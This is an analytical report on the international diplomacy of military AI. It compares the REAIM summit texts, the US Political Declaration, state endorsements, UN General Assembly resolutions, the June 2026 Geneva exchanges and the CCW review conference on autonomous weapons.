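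| Pathways to Action (2026) | Promote robust testing; put requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement; certify systems where appropriate; link each system to the uses for which it has passed testing | States and individuals remain accountable for actions and omissions; set clear chains of command; consider digital forensics and after-action reviews |

The summits' wording on testing became more specific. In 2023 testing was part of a warning and in 2024 it was a topic for discussion, but by 2026 the wording was precise enough for an official to turn into a contract clause. A ministry buying software that recommends targets could require the supplier to meet a set standard and list the uses for which the software had passed testing. If a unit then used the software for something else, there would at least be a record that it had not been tested for that use.

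The 2026 text still leaves the testing standard to each state. Requirements should be "proportionate to intended benefits and risks", which a ministry could read as permission to test less when it expects a large military advantage. Unlike the Political Declaration, the paragraph on testing does not mention retesting after a system enters service. Other paragraphs partly fill this gap by calling for monitoring throughout a system's life and regular updates to risk assessments.

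The wording on accountability also became more exact, but the commitment became weaker. In 2023 the endorsers said what they would work to ensure. In 2026 they described what accountability requires in far more detail, but invited everyone to do it. Endorsers may find it easier to agree on details when they don't have to promise anything.

### The Global Commission's report

Much of the detail in the 2026 text resembles that in *Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch foreign ministry launched this expert body at the first summit. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The 17 other commissioners included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz, who worked on policy for such weapons at the Pentagon. The Hague Centre for Strategic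 Studies, a Dutch think tank, provided the secretariat.

The title refers to the report's main idea, that developers and militaries should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. By the time an operator receives a badly designed system, there may be little that he or she can do about it. The report makes five core recommendations:

1. Anchor military AI in international law and ethical principles.
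2. Agree, in legally binding form, that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons stays under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, companies and civil society.
5. Create a central network of experts to help states that lack expertise.

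Pathways to Action includes only the first and third of these, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals, and that governments are wary of paying for new institutions.

That count is fair but slightly harsh. The 2026 text calls for regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which would serve some of the purposes of an expert network. It also includes many of the Commission's more detailed recommendations, including audit trails, incident reporting, risk assessments before deployment and after-action reviews. The paragraph asking companies to address the design of user interfaces is very close to the Commission's wording.

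However, the summit text often kept the general topic of a recommendation but left out the details. GC REAIM said that audit trails must record the points at which humans intervened, the model's settings, its training data, software patches and outputs. It also wanted testing as robust as for other safety-critical systems, and more frequent testing of systems that continue to learn in service. Pathways to Action includes none of these details.

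Pathways to Action cuts back GC REAIM's proposals most on accidents between states. GC REAIM wanted a legally binding agreement on preventing military AI incidents, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. After a series of accidents in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. The Commission credits that agreement with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes. It also proposed an international repository of AI incidents. Pathways to Action comes closest to these proposals with the voluntary measures and a suggestion that states consider crisis communication. Ermert reports that some at A Coruña still hoped for an agreement on an incident database.

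These omissions were probably deliberate, because the governments closest to REAIM knew of the Commission's recommendations well before Spain presented its text. The Commission thanks Spain's foreign and defence ministries, and ministries from all five co-hosts of the Seoul summit, for commenting on its drafts.

### The fourth summit

After A Coruña it was unclear whether REAIM would continue. RSIS noted in February 2026 that the summit had ended with no host named for another and no sign that one would follow. The process had lost momentum because of the delay from 2025 to 2026, and support for the outcome document had fallen. RSIS argued that, with three such documents already written, any further summit should focus on concrete ways to implement limits on military AI.

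Many governments also wondered whether they still needed REAIM now that the UN General Assembly had taken up the subject. In the 2025 consultations, Afina reports, a significant number of states in several regions doubted that a negotiating forum outside the UN could last. The UN has clear rules of procedure, and small foreign ministries cannot send people to every meeting. RSIS rejects the idea that the UN process caused the split at A Coruña, since REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions. That shows the founders did not intend a rivalry, but it does not make it easier for a small ministry to take part in both.

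On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that Nairobi would host the fourth summit, the first in Africa. The original dates were 7 and 8 April 2027, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026), another RSIS commentary. Kenya has since moved the summit to 14 and 15 April, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). Kenya's Ministry of Defence confirmed the new dates in a late October press release, *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*.

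Kenya is a natural choice because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and held both African consultations. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said Nairobi would focus on "practical implementation", including capacity building and the readiness of institutions, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in April 2027, Africa’s first*.

Harjani argues that Kenya should not make another outcome document the main goal. He proposes working groups to write guidelines on specific issues, a permanent forum with companies, and larger regional consultations to build expertise. He also sees a continuing role for REAIM in technical subjects that the General Assembly is poorly suited to handle, such as how to test military AI and how it affects commanders' decisions. Working groups look like the best of these ideas, because the 2026 text left its hardest questions to individual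 states. A group on testing, for example, could propose which tests a program that recommends targets should have to pass before an army uses it.

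## Which states endorsed and which stayed out

Fifty-four states had endorsed the Political Declaration by March 2024. The REAIM outcome documents drew about 60 endorsements in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 45 in 2026. Most endorsers of the Declaration and of the 2026 text are European. Some of the strongest military powers have withheld endorsements. China has endorsed only the 2023 summit text, and the United States refused to endorse the 2026 one.

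### The counts

Depp notes that no other government publicly supported the draft Declaration when the United States presented it in February 2023. By 1 November 2023 it had 31 endorsers, including the United States. Later that month, the State Department's release on the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* named 45 endorsers besides the United States, for a total of 46. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47 on 22 November. In DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (January 2024), a Pentagon official gave the total as 51. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 endorsers by the time of their first plenary meeting that March.

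These figures differ mostly because governments kept joining, but also because some counts leave out the United States. The November 2023 list is out of date. It omits Bahrain, which by March 2024 was due to help chair one of the endorsers' working groups. It is unclear whether the State Department still updates a public list.

Sources give different counts of who endorsed REAIM's 2023 Call to Action. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gives 60 countries, while RSIS gives "more than 50". Part of the gap may come from whether reporters counted territories, since the Dutch government's official page is titled *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*. The 2024 figure is firmer. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 61 endorsing states, out of more than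 90 that sent representatives.

In 2026, 35 states endorsed Pathways to Action on the closing day of the summit (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40. An undated list on the *A Coruña Declaration* page of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 names. Late endorsements are normal because several ministries in each capital have to approve the text, so the closing-day figure understates support.

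The share of attending countries that signed fell after 2023. Courthouse News reported in 2023 that 20 attending nations had not signed, which suggests that about three quarters had. About two thirds signed in 2024. In 2026, 35 of 85 had signed by the closing day, or 41 percent. If all 45 names on Spain's list attended, the share would be just over half. The 85 may include some delegations that could not sign as states, because Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) counts countries and international organisations together.

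### Ten states and four texts

The table shows the positions of ten states. The first column is based on the State Department's November 2023 list and the last on Spain's list. A dash means the cited accounts of that summit do not name the country.

| State | Political Declaration (November 2023) | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
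| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | No | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | — | No (not invited) | No |
| India | No | — | — | No |
| Israel | No | — | — | No |
| Ukraine | No | — | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | No | — | — | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes (co-host) | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | — | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | — | Yes | Yes |

India, Israel and Pakistan had still not endorsed the Declaration in March 2024, according to Depp. Ukraine may have joined after November 2023.

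China endorsed the 2023 document in The Hague, though some later reports deny it. Courthouse News named China among the signatories at the time, and RSIS and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) confirm it. Waldersee writes that around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the first two summits. That is correct for Seoul, but it merges two documents with different endorsers.

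### Why support fell in 2026

Several delegates in A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also cites the months lost to the summit's postponement as a factor, and attributes the transatlantic tension to fear that the United States might annex Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

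Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, gave Waldersee a different reason, saying some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the same problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries go ahead.

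The lists offer a rough check on these explanations. Of the 46 states that had endorsed the Declaration by the November 2023 release, 34 are also on Spain's list. The 12 missing states include the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia. Poland is on neither list. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 endorsed the 2026 text. The absence of Poland and all three Baltic states fits the delegates' account, because these countries border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. But Japan and South Korea also rely on American protection, and both endorsed the text. Slow approval at home would also keep a state off the list, so an absence doesn't show which explanation is right.

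Afina's explanation fits the texts better. Pathways to Action is the most practical of the three summit documents, and it attracted the fewest endorsers. If that is the cause, REAIM faces a trade-off between useful detail and signatures. Giacomo Persi Paoli, also of UNIDIR, warned of this in 2024, when he told reporters that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off.

### China

In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN secretary-general, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for the UN to play "its due role" and for governance frameworks based on "broad participation and extensive consensus". It also asks countries, "especially those major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a request clearly aimed at the United States.

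The submission does not mention REAIM or the Political Declaration, so it is evidence of what China prefers, not a stated reason for refusing either. That preference readily explains why China did not endorse the Declaration, since one rival drafted it and the endorsers discuss it among themselves. It explains China's refusal of later REAIM texts less well, because China accepted the first one and the format barely changed afterwards.

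China also does not seem to object to most of the content. In its submission, it calls for human responsibility, human control of weapon systems, compliance with humanitarian law, risk assessment and training for personnel, all of which are in the Blueprint. It goes further than any of the four texts by proposing a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk.

The nuclear clause may explain why China did not endorse the Blueprint in 2024, since the Call to Action had no such clause. It does not explain why China also stayed out of Spain's text, which left out nuclear weapons. China may have stayed out of both because the texts became more specific while its relations with the United States got worse. This is a guess, though RSIS also mentions the worsening relations.

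### Russia

The organisers did not invite Russia to the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, DW reports, so it is absent from the Seoul list. An invitation would probably have made little difference. Russia opposed the General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2025, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

However, the decision not to invite Russia gives some support to the Chinese complaint about participation. It also meant that the armies fighting the largest war in Europe did not discuss these texts together at the REAIM meeting in Seoul. Brekelmans openly accepted these drawbacks in 2024, saying "we will never have the whole world on board". In 2026 he told Waldersee that Russia and China were "moving very fast" on AI, and that this made both development and work on responsible use more urgent.

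### India and Israel

India has put one objection on record, at the UN rather than at REAIM. It supported the 2025 UN resolution on military AI as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" there, including for new technologies such as AI.

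This legal disagreement is substantial because human rights law can protect the right to life more strictly than humanitarian law, which permits attacks on enemy combatants without first trying to arrest them. A government that accepts only humanitarian law has fewer rules to follow when software recommends a target.

The objection could explain India's absence from the 2026 list, because Spain presented the summit with "special emphasis" on humanitarian law and human rights. But India also stayed out of the Political Declaration, which names humanitarian law but not human rights law, so it must have had another reason there, perhaps its habit of avoiding texts drafted by a small group of other states. India voted for the UN resolution, so it does not refuse to discuss the subject altogether.

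Israel's reasons for staying out are harder to establish. Depp names it as one of the nuclear-armed states that the United States should try to bring in, but does not explain why it had stayed out. Israel may want to avoid outside scrutiny of its targeting software, but its absence from a list doesn't prove that. It does not reject all international AI agreements, since it has signed the Council of Europe's convention, which does not cover defence.

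Unlike India, Pakistan endorsed Pathways to Action, after hosting one of the regional consultations that preceded it. The rivalry between the two countries or a shared distrust of outside rules therefore does not fully explain why India stayed out.

### The United States

The United States was active in the first two summits and endorsed both texts, but its policy changed before the third. By February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, described the United States and China as "increasingly detached" from REAIM, "at least for the moment". Michael Horowitz had worked on the Political Declaration at the Pentagon, so he is not a neutral observer of its neglect.

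Waldersee's report from A Coruña gives no official American reason for the refusal. The closest thing to one came a few months earlier, when the United States opposed the UN resolution. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the Trump administration warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers. The administration also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

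These reasons do not apply well to REAIM, because the summits are not part of the UN, the 2026 text is not binding, and each state decides how to carry it out. The public record does not show whether the administration saw Pathways to Action as a step towards the sort of regime it had opposed or simply wanted to avoid a European-led text that month.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays a harsher explanation of the American refusal from the *Beijing Daily*, which argued that Washington feared international rules would slow its deployment of AI and erode its lead. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) lends this some support, since it says that the country is "committed to leading on AI" and is integrating it into its armed forces. But the article describes the United States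 as refusing "binding" rules, which were not on offer in A Coruña, and the passage on American motives that Geopolitechs relays gives no comparable account of China's own refusal.

#### An agreement with China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries were the two absentees, met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed, outside REAIM, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

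As Bessent described it, the agreement is closer to a limit on delegation than most of what the summits produced, because it calls for a person to be involved in a specific decision, the launch of a major operation. But the wording is very loose. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", so a general who approved a campaign on its first day would satisfy it even if software then chose every target. His remarks, made in a television interview, are also only one side's account of a conversation. Still, the agreement is evidence against the idea that the two governments stayed out of REAIM because they reject human involvement in principle; they seem to object more to who sets the terms.

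### Has the United States left its own Declaration?

The Political Declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so a government could end its endorsement with a public statement or stop acting on the declaration.

The United States has made no known statement renouncing the Declaration. Its objections in 2025 were to UN control over AI, not to the Declaration, which was partly an American alternative to rules made elsewhere. The administration's other statements are also compatible with the Declaration. In its 2025 thematic statement, the United States argued that "secure, robust, and resilient" AI will reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of events. State Department officials made much the same case for the Declaration in 2023.

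The Declaration commits endorsers to promote its measures to the rest of the world and to support other appropriate efforts towards responsible use. Since 2025 the United States has voted against one such effort and declined to join another. It could argue that neither was "appropriate", and nothing in the text would disprove this. Just Security calls the current position a "stark contrast" to an earlier period of American leadership, in which it includes the launch of the Declaration.

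The United States probably remains an endorser but no longer puts effort into the Declaration. This inference rests on the lack of a renunciation and on American conduct in other forums. The State Department's 2023 release also called the Declaration a demonstration of "the Biden-Harris Administration's commitment", which gives a successor from the other party little reason to promote it. But officials could still be working quietly with other endorsers, and the evidence does not establish that the United States has withdrawn or that it still leads the effort.

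The difference may not matter much to the other endorsers. Their commitments do not depend on Washington's, and Canada or Austria could call the next meeting. But the State Department recruited the endorsers and hosted the first plenary, and no other government has an obvious reason to take over a text so closely identified with American policy.

### What a long list is worth

In January 2024 Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, said he was proud that the Declaration's endorsers were "not just the usual suspects", DefenseScoop reported. The endorsers do include Libya, Malawi and Morocco, which are not American treaty allies in the way that Japan or Germany is. But the November 2023 list also includes Iceland, which has no standing army, and San Marino, which has about 34,000 inhabitants. Their endorsements place almost no burden on them and change very little about how anyone fights.

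Small militaries still matter, because many will buy AI from abroad, and a buyer that has promised to test its systems has a reason to ask the seller for test results. Depp argues that the United States may want to base autonomous systems in countries such as the Philippines, and that disagreement over what is safe could make it hard for allied forces to work together. He named the Philippines and Norway as the top priorities for American diplomacy. Both have now endorsed Pathways to Action, which the United States refused to endorse.

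The more informative endorsements come from states with capable forces and something to lose. France and the United Kingdom, which have nuclear weapons, are on at least three of the four lists. South Korea is on all four despite facing a hostile neighbour. Ukraine endorsed the 2024 and 2026 texts while it was at war and sending AI-enabled drones into combat.

Neither text commits a state to change how its own forces use AI, so Ukraine's endorsement may show that the principles require so little that even a country fighting for survival loses nothing by accepting them. A less convincing reading is that such a country can accept the principles and still defend itself, which would answer the prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described.

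A state's absence from a list of endorsers is also hard to interpret, because it can object to the content, the host, the other participants or a single legal phrase. States can also endorse a text without intending to change anything. China's submission to the UN contains commitments that many endorsers have never made, and India voted for a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, far more support than any of the four texts has had.

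The lists are therefore better evidence of diplomatic alignment than of military restraint. They also show which governments have made a public promise that others can hold them to. In 2024 Brekelmans wrote that agreed principles were needed partly "to confront countries that break rules", but Russia and China, which he seems to have had most in mind, had not endorsed that year's text. Other governments can still criticise them under humanitarian law, but can't accuse them of breaking a commitment to the text.

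## The UN talks on military AI beyond autonomous weapons

The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, have drafted a General Assembly resolution on military AI each autumn since 2024. Each resolution has set up the next stage of the talks, but none limits what militaries may delegate to machines. The table shows the votes for and against each resolution, and the abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Next stage |
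|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (resolution 79/239) | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | A report by the secretary-general |
| 2025 (resolution 80/58) | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| 2026 | 171 in favour | Follows the committee vote | A "structured dialogue" |

### Resolution 79/239 (2024)

The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms as its main legal point that international law "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of the life cycle of military AI. It names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. The life cycle runs from "pre-design" to decommissioning and includes sale and procurement, so the resolution covers exports, which had been dropped from the Political Declaration by November 2023.

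The words "matters governed by it" make the statement almost circular. A government that thinks human rights law does not govern armed conflict can accept the sentence without changing its view. The statement still makes it harder to argue that AI is too new for existing law to cover. Iran came close to that argument a year later, when its delegate called it "premature" to claim that international law fully applies to AI, according to UN Transcripts' automatic record of the debate, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

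The Assembly also defined "responsible application" as using human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy AI in compliance with international law. Apart from legal compliance, almost any defence ministry would claim these qualities for its own software. The preamble mentions a need for safeguards relating to human judgment and control over the use of force but does not describe any. The operative paragraphs, which contain a resolution's decisions, mostly "encourage" states to assess the technology and discuss it.

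The resolution's firmest instruction was for the secretary-general to collect views and write a report with a "specific focus" on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That restriction applied only to the report. The resolution itself counts weapons among the military uses of AI and calls for the UN talks on military AI and those on autonomous weapons to complement each other.

Only North Korea and Russia opposed the draft in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

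### The secretary-general's report (2025)

The report, document A/80/78, came out in June 2025. The Assembly had asked for a summary of states' views, a catalogue of existing and emerging proposals for rules, and an annex with the submissions. It had also told the secretary-general to invite views from regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. Contributors raised worries about rushed targeting decisions and unintended escalation between states.

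Russia sent a detailed submission even though it had voted against requesting the report, and China sent one too. The report therefore has some value that the REAIM texts lack, because it put both governments' positions on record in the same process as everyone else's. But the report is a summary, so no one had to reconcile those positions. In November 2025 Russia complained that the sponsors' next draft took no account of its approach.

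According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Resolution 80/58 convened the Geneva exchanges so that states could discuss the report's observations and conclusions, including the proposals for rules and possible next steps.

### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one. Its position had changed much more than the text had. The Dutch delegate, introducing the 2025 draft, described the three days of exchanges as its main new element. He or she promised a "gradual step by step approach" and said that the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint". The UN Secretariat estimated the extra cost of the meeting at about $78,000.

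The American delegation said in its explanation of vote that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". A three-day discussion that cannot decide anything is a very small step towards the "global governance regime" the delegation warned of. The objection makes more sense as a concern about what the talks could lead to, since each resolution has led to a somewhat larger process than the one before.

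The US delegation also rejected any reference to human rights law as relevant to the subject, although the United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, which named human rights law in its first operative paragraph. The change of administration explains the reversal better than anything in the text.

The delegate added that the United States welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI "outside the UN". Three months later, it declined to endorse a text from the REAIM summit at A Coruña, which was held outside the UN. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) also reports that the United States has suspended its efforts on the Political Declaration, but adds that Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role. Trump's later conversation with Xi suggests that the administration will discuss military AI directly with a rival, but there is little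 sign of the wider engagement that its delegate welcomed.

That morning the committee also approved a resolution on a new permanent UN mechanism for cybersecurity. The United States joined the consensus, though it complained about the cost and about references to gender. The administration therefore does not refuse every UN forum on a military technology. The cybersecurity mechanism works by consensus, so the United States can block any outcome it dislikes.

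### How the major powers voted

The next table shows what the main powers, and the other states that opposed one of the resolutions, did at each stage of the process. A dash means the cited accounts do not record whether a state took part.

| State | 2024 resolution | 2025 resolution | Geneva exchanges, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Stayed away |
| Russia | Against | Against | Attended |
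| China | Did not oppose | For | Attended |
| India | Did not oppose | For | — |
| France and United Kingdom | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | — |
| Israel | Did not oppose | Against | — |
| North Korea | Against | Against | — |
| Burundi | Did not oppose | Against | — |

Russia gave the longest list of objections in 2025. It said the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, with criteria such as "trustworthy" that are not in humanitarian law. It objected to the favourable mention of the REAIM summits, the references to human rights law and the role for companies and civil society. It also argued that the draft exaggerated the risks, because AI in weapon systems can reduce errors and miscalculation.

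Some of these points are self-serving, but Mexico and Iran shared Russia's dislike of the word "responsible". Mexico voted for the resolution but similarly complained that the sponsors had decided what the word meant before UN members had agreed on it. Mexico also thought the debate was lopsided, because some countries already use military AI and others do not. Iran, which said it would abstain, suspected that "responsible application" would become a way to restrict who may have the technology.

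Other supporters wanted a stronger text. Mexico regretted the resistance to a clear reference to human control. Egypt, a member of the core group behind the resolution, objected to mentioning human control in a "thinned out manner" and wanted the Assembly to define judgment, control and use. It also argued that the text should not present the opportunities of military AI as equal to the risks. The large majority in favour therefore includes governments that consider the resolution too weak and some that would resist anything stricter.

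The committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs, none of which received more than four votes against. The paragraph affirming that international law applies had the most abstentions, at 12, with 144 votes in favour and one against. India abstained on it over human rights law. Fewer delegations voted on the paragraphs than on the whole text, so the lower number of votes in favour is not entirely due to dissent.

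### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first UN gathering of their kind. Resolution 80/58 opened them to all member and observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. The United States was the most notable absentee.

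Experts began by describing how armies already use AI. One example was the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The United States, which has perhaps the most experience of using such software in war, was not present to describe or defend it.

According to Klare, many participants argued that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment and make escalation and civilian casualties more likely. Many also said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

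The measures under discussion covered a wide range:

- a legally binding ban on the use of AI in targeting systems
- a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing humans
- exchanges of information between states

The ban would go much further than anything in the Political Declaration or the REAIM texts. States would also find it very hard to agree on, because armies already use AI in targeting and some regard it as a success. The pledge is more interesting because it comes close to a reserved decision. Its effect would depend on what counts as involvement. If a program lists 50 people and an officer picks 10 of them, the officer has made the final choice, but the program has excluded everyone else and shaped what the officer sees. Only a strict version of the pledge would prohibit that use.

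Participants did not agree on any of these measures. Russia was "adamantly opposed" to binding ones, in Klare's words.

#### A new UN process?

Much of the meeting was about where states should talk next. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to every member, and that for many the obvious choice was an open-ended working group, which any member can join and which reports to the General Assembly. Several states wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Klare describes the outcome more cautiously, as broad agreement that further consultations would be useful. The two accounts are compatible, but a government can support more consultations without wanting a new body.

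China supported a new process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice about anything that would constrain its military advantages.

Russia said it did not object to a dialogue, provided it was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. The last condition matters most while Washington refuses to take part, because Russia could cite the American absence to reject any process that others set up. Russia also called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

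Russia proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and makes recommendations by consensus. Just Security suspects that Russia made the proposal in bad faith. Earlier in 2026, the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, and the Commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. But Russia had already recommended the Commission in November 2025 as a cheaper place to hold the talks, and Belarus had also described it as an appropriate forum. Russia's preference for a body in which any one state can block an outcome therefore seems genuine, whatever it thought of the proposal's chances in June.

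Resolution 80/58 assigned the Office for Disarmament Affairs to write a "factual summary" of the exchanges for the First Committee. Such a summary records what participants said, and states neither negotiate it nor commit to anything through it. Russia had complained before the meeting that the draft left the status of any final report unclear.

#### UNIDIR's new centre

UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on the last day of the exchanges. In October 2026 it announced a forum within the centre for governments, companies and researchers who work on military AI. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre also plans work on how armed groups misuse AI. Talks between governments cannot address this misuse directly because those groups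 do not attend.

Geiss said that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The American funding seems inconsistent with the statement that the United States will reject UN efforts on military AI. Washington may object to rules but not to research, and a research institute can't adopt rules. The centre can maintain expertise and contacts between meetings, but only governments can decide what their armies must do.

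### The 2026 resolution

The First Committee approved the third Dutch and South Korean resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). That was eight more than in the committee's 2025 vote. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The full Assembly votes after the committee, and in both previous years it voted in December.

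This series contains the only UN resolutions on military AI in general. Nguyen calls it the only one of its kind, but the General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and, in 2025, one on AI in nuclear command systems.

A structured dialogue sounds more regular than the informal exchanges and less formal than the working group that many states had wanted in June. The name doesn't specify how often states will meet or whether they will negotiate a text. The choice fits the sponsors' promise to move gradually, and it keeps the word "responsible", to which Mexico, Iran and Russia had objected.

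Timing was also a problem for the sponsors. Just Security pointed out in July that the First Committee would meet in October, but the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would not decide the future of their talks on autonomous weapons until November. A new working group might have competed with those talks, while waiting for the decision would have delayed the sponsors by a year. A dialogue was a reasonable compromise because states could begin discussing decision support and other military uses without prejudging the CCW decision.

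The rules of procedure may matter more than the name. Just Security suggests that guaranteeing consensus for any outcome could make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, and the American vote for the cybersecurity mechanism slightly supports this. But consensus can be slow. In 2025, Iran's delegate to the cybersecurity talks observed that, after 25 years of deliberation, states still disagreed significantly on how international law applies in that field. With majority voting, states could adopt recommendations on military AI much sooner, but probably without the United States and perhaps over Russia's objection. The recommendations would not be binding, so their main use would be to influence governments that had accepted them. The absence of two major military powers would seriously limit that influence but would not make the recommendations useless.

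### How the CCW talks differ

The CCW talks are older and narrower, and they are closer to producing a text for a possible agreement. The convention's parties established an expert group in 2016, and its task in 2026 was to finish a set of elements for an instrument (a treaty or something weaker) on lethal autonomous weapons.

| | CCW talks | General Assembly's work on military AI |
|---|---|---|
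| Subject | Lethal autonomous weapons | Military AI in general, with most attention to other uses |
| Who decides | The convention's 128 parties | All 193 UN members |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Majority vote |
| Who may attend | All states and non-governmental organisations | All states, organisations, academics, civil society and industry (June 2026 exchanges) |
| Task after 2026 | Draft an instrument over two years | Hold a structured dialogue |

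The boundary between the two subjects is less clear than in the table. The same image-recognition model could guide a drone that selects its own targets and also produce a list of targets for an officer to approve. The CCW talks cover the drone but not the list, although the software might make the same mistake in both, such as confusing a lorry with a missile launcher.

Decision rules explain much of the manoeuvring over venues. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can prevent an outcome. According to Just Security, this is why many major military states want to keep autonomous weapons there. Governments that want a treaty have used the General Assembly to put pressure on those states. Austria sponsors a separate Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which in 2025 called on the CCW's parties to complete their work but did not create a rival process. It passed in committee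 that year by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. In 2026, 163 states supported it, according to the headline of the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

#### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026, after five days and a night of negotiation. Its chair, Julien Thöni, said the 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing".

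The agreement leaves open whether the future measures will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, while Arab News' report under the same headline (2026) attributes it to Russia's opposition. The headline emphasises more talks without a firm commitment, whereas Thöni emphasised the start of drafting. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have moved from listing elements towards writing an instrument, which is progress after more than a decade, but they have not agreed on what kind of instrument it will be, and any one of them can block the finished draft.

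Three days later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons should begin urgently. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also described current wars as proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting and warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". Much of his warning was therefore about targeting software, which extends well beyond autonomous weapons.

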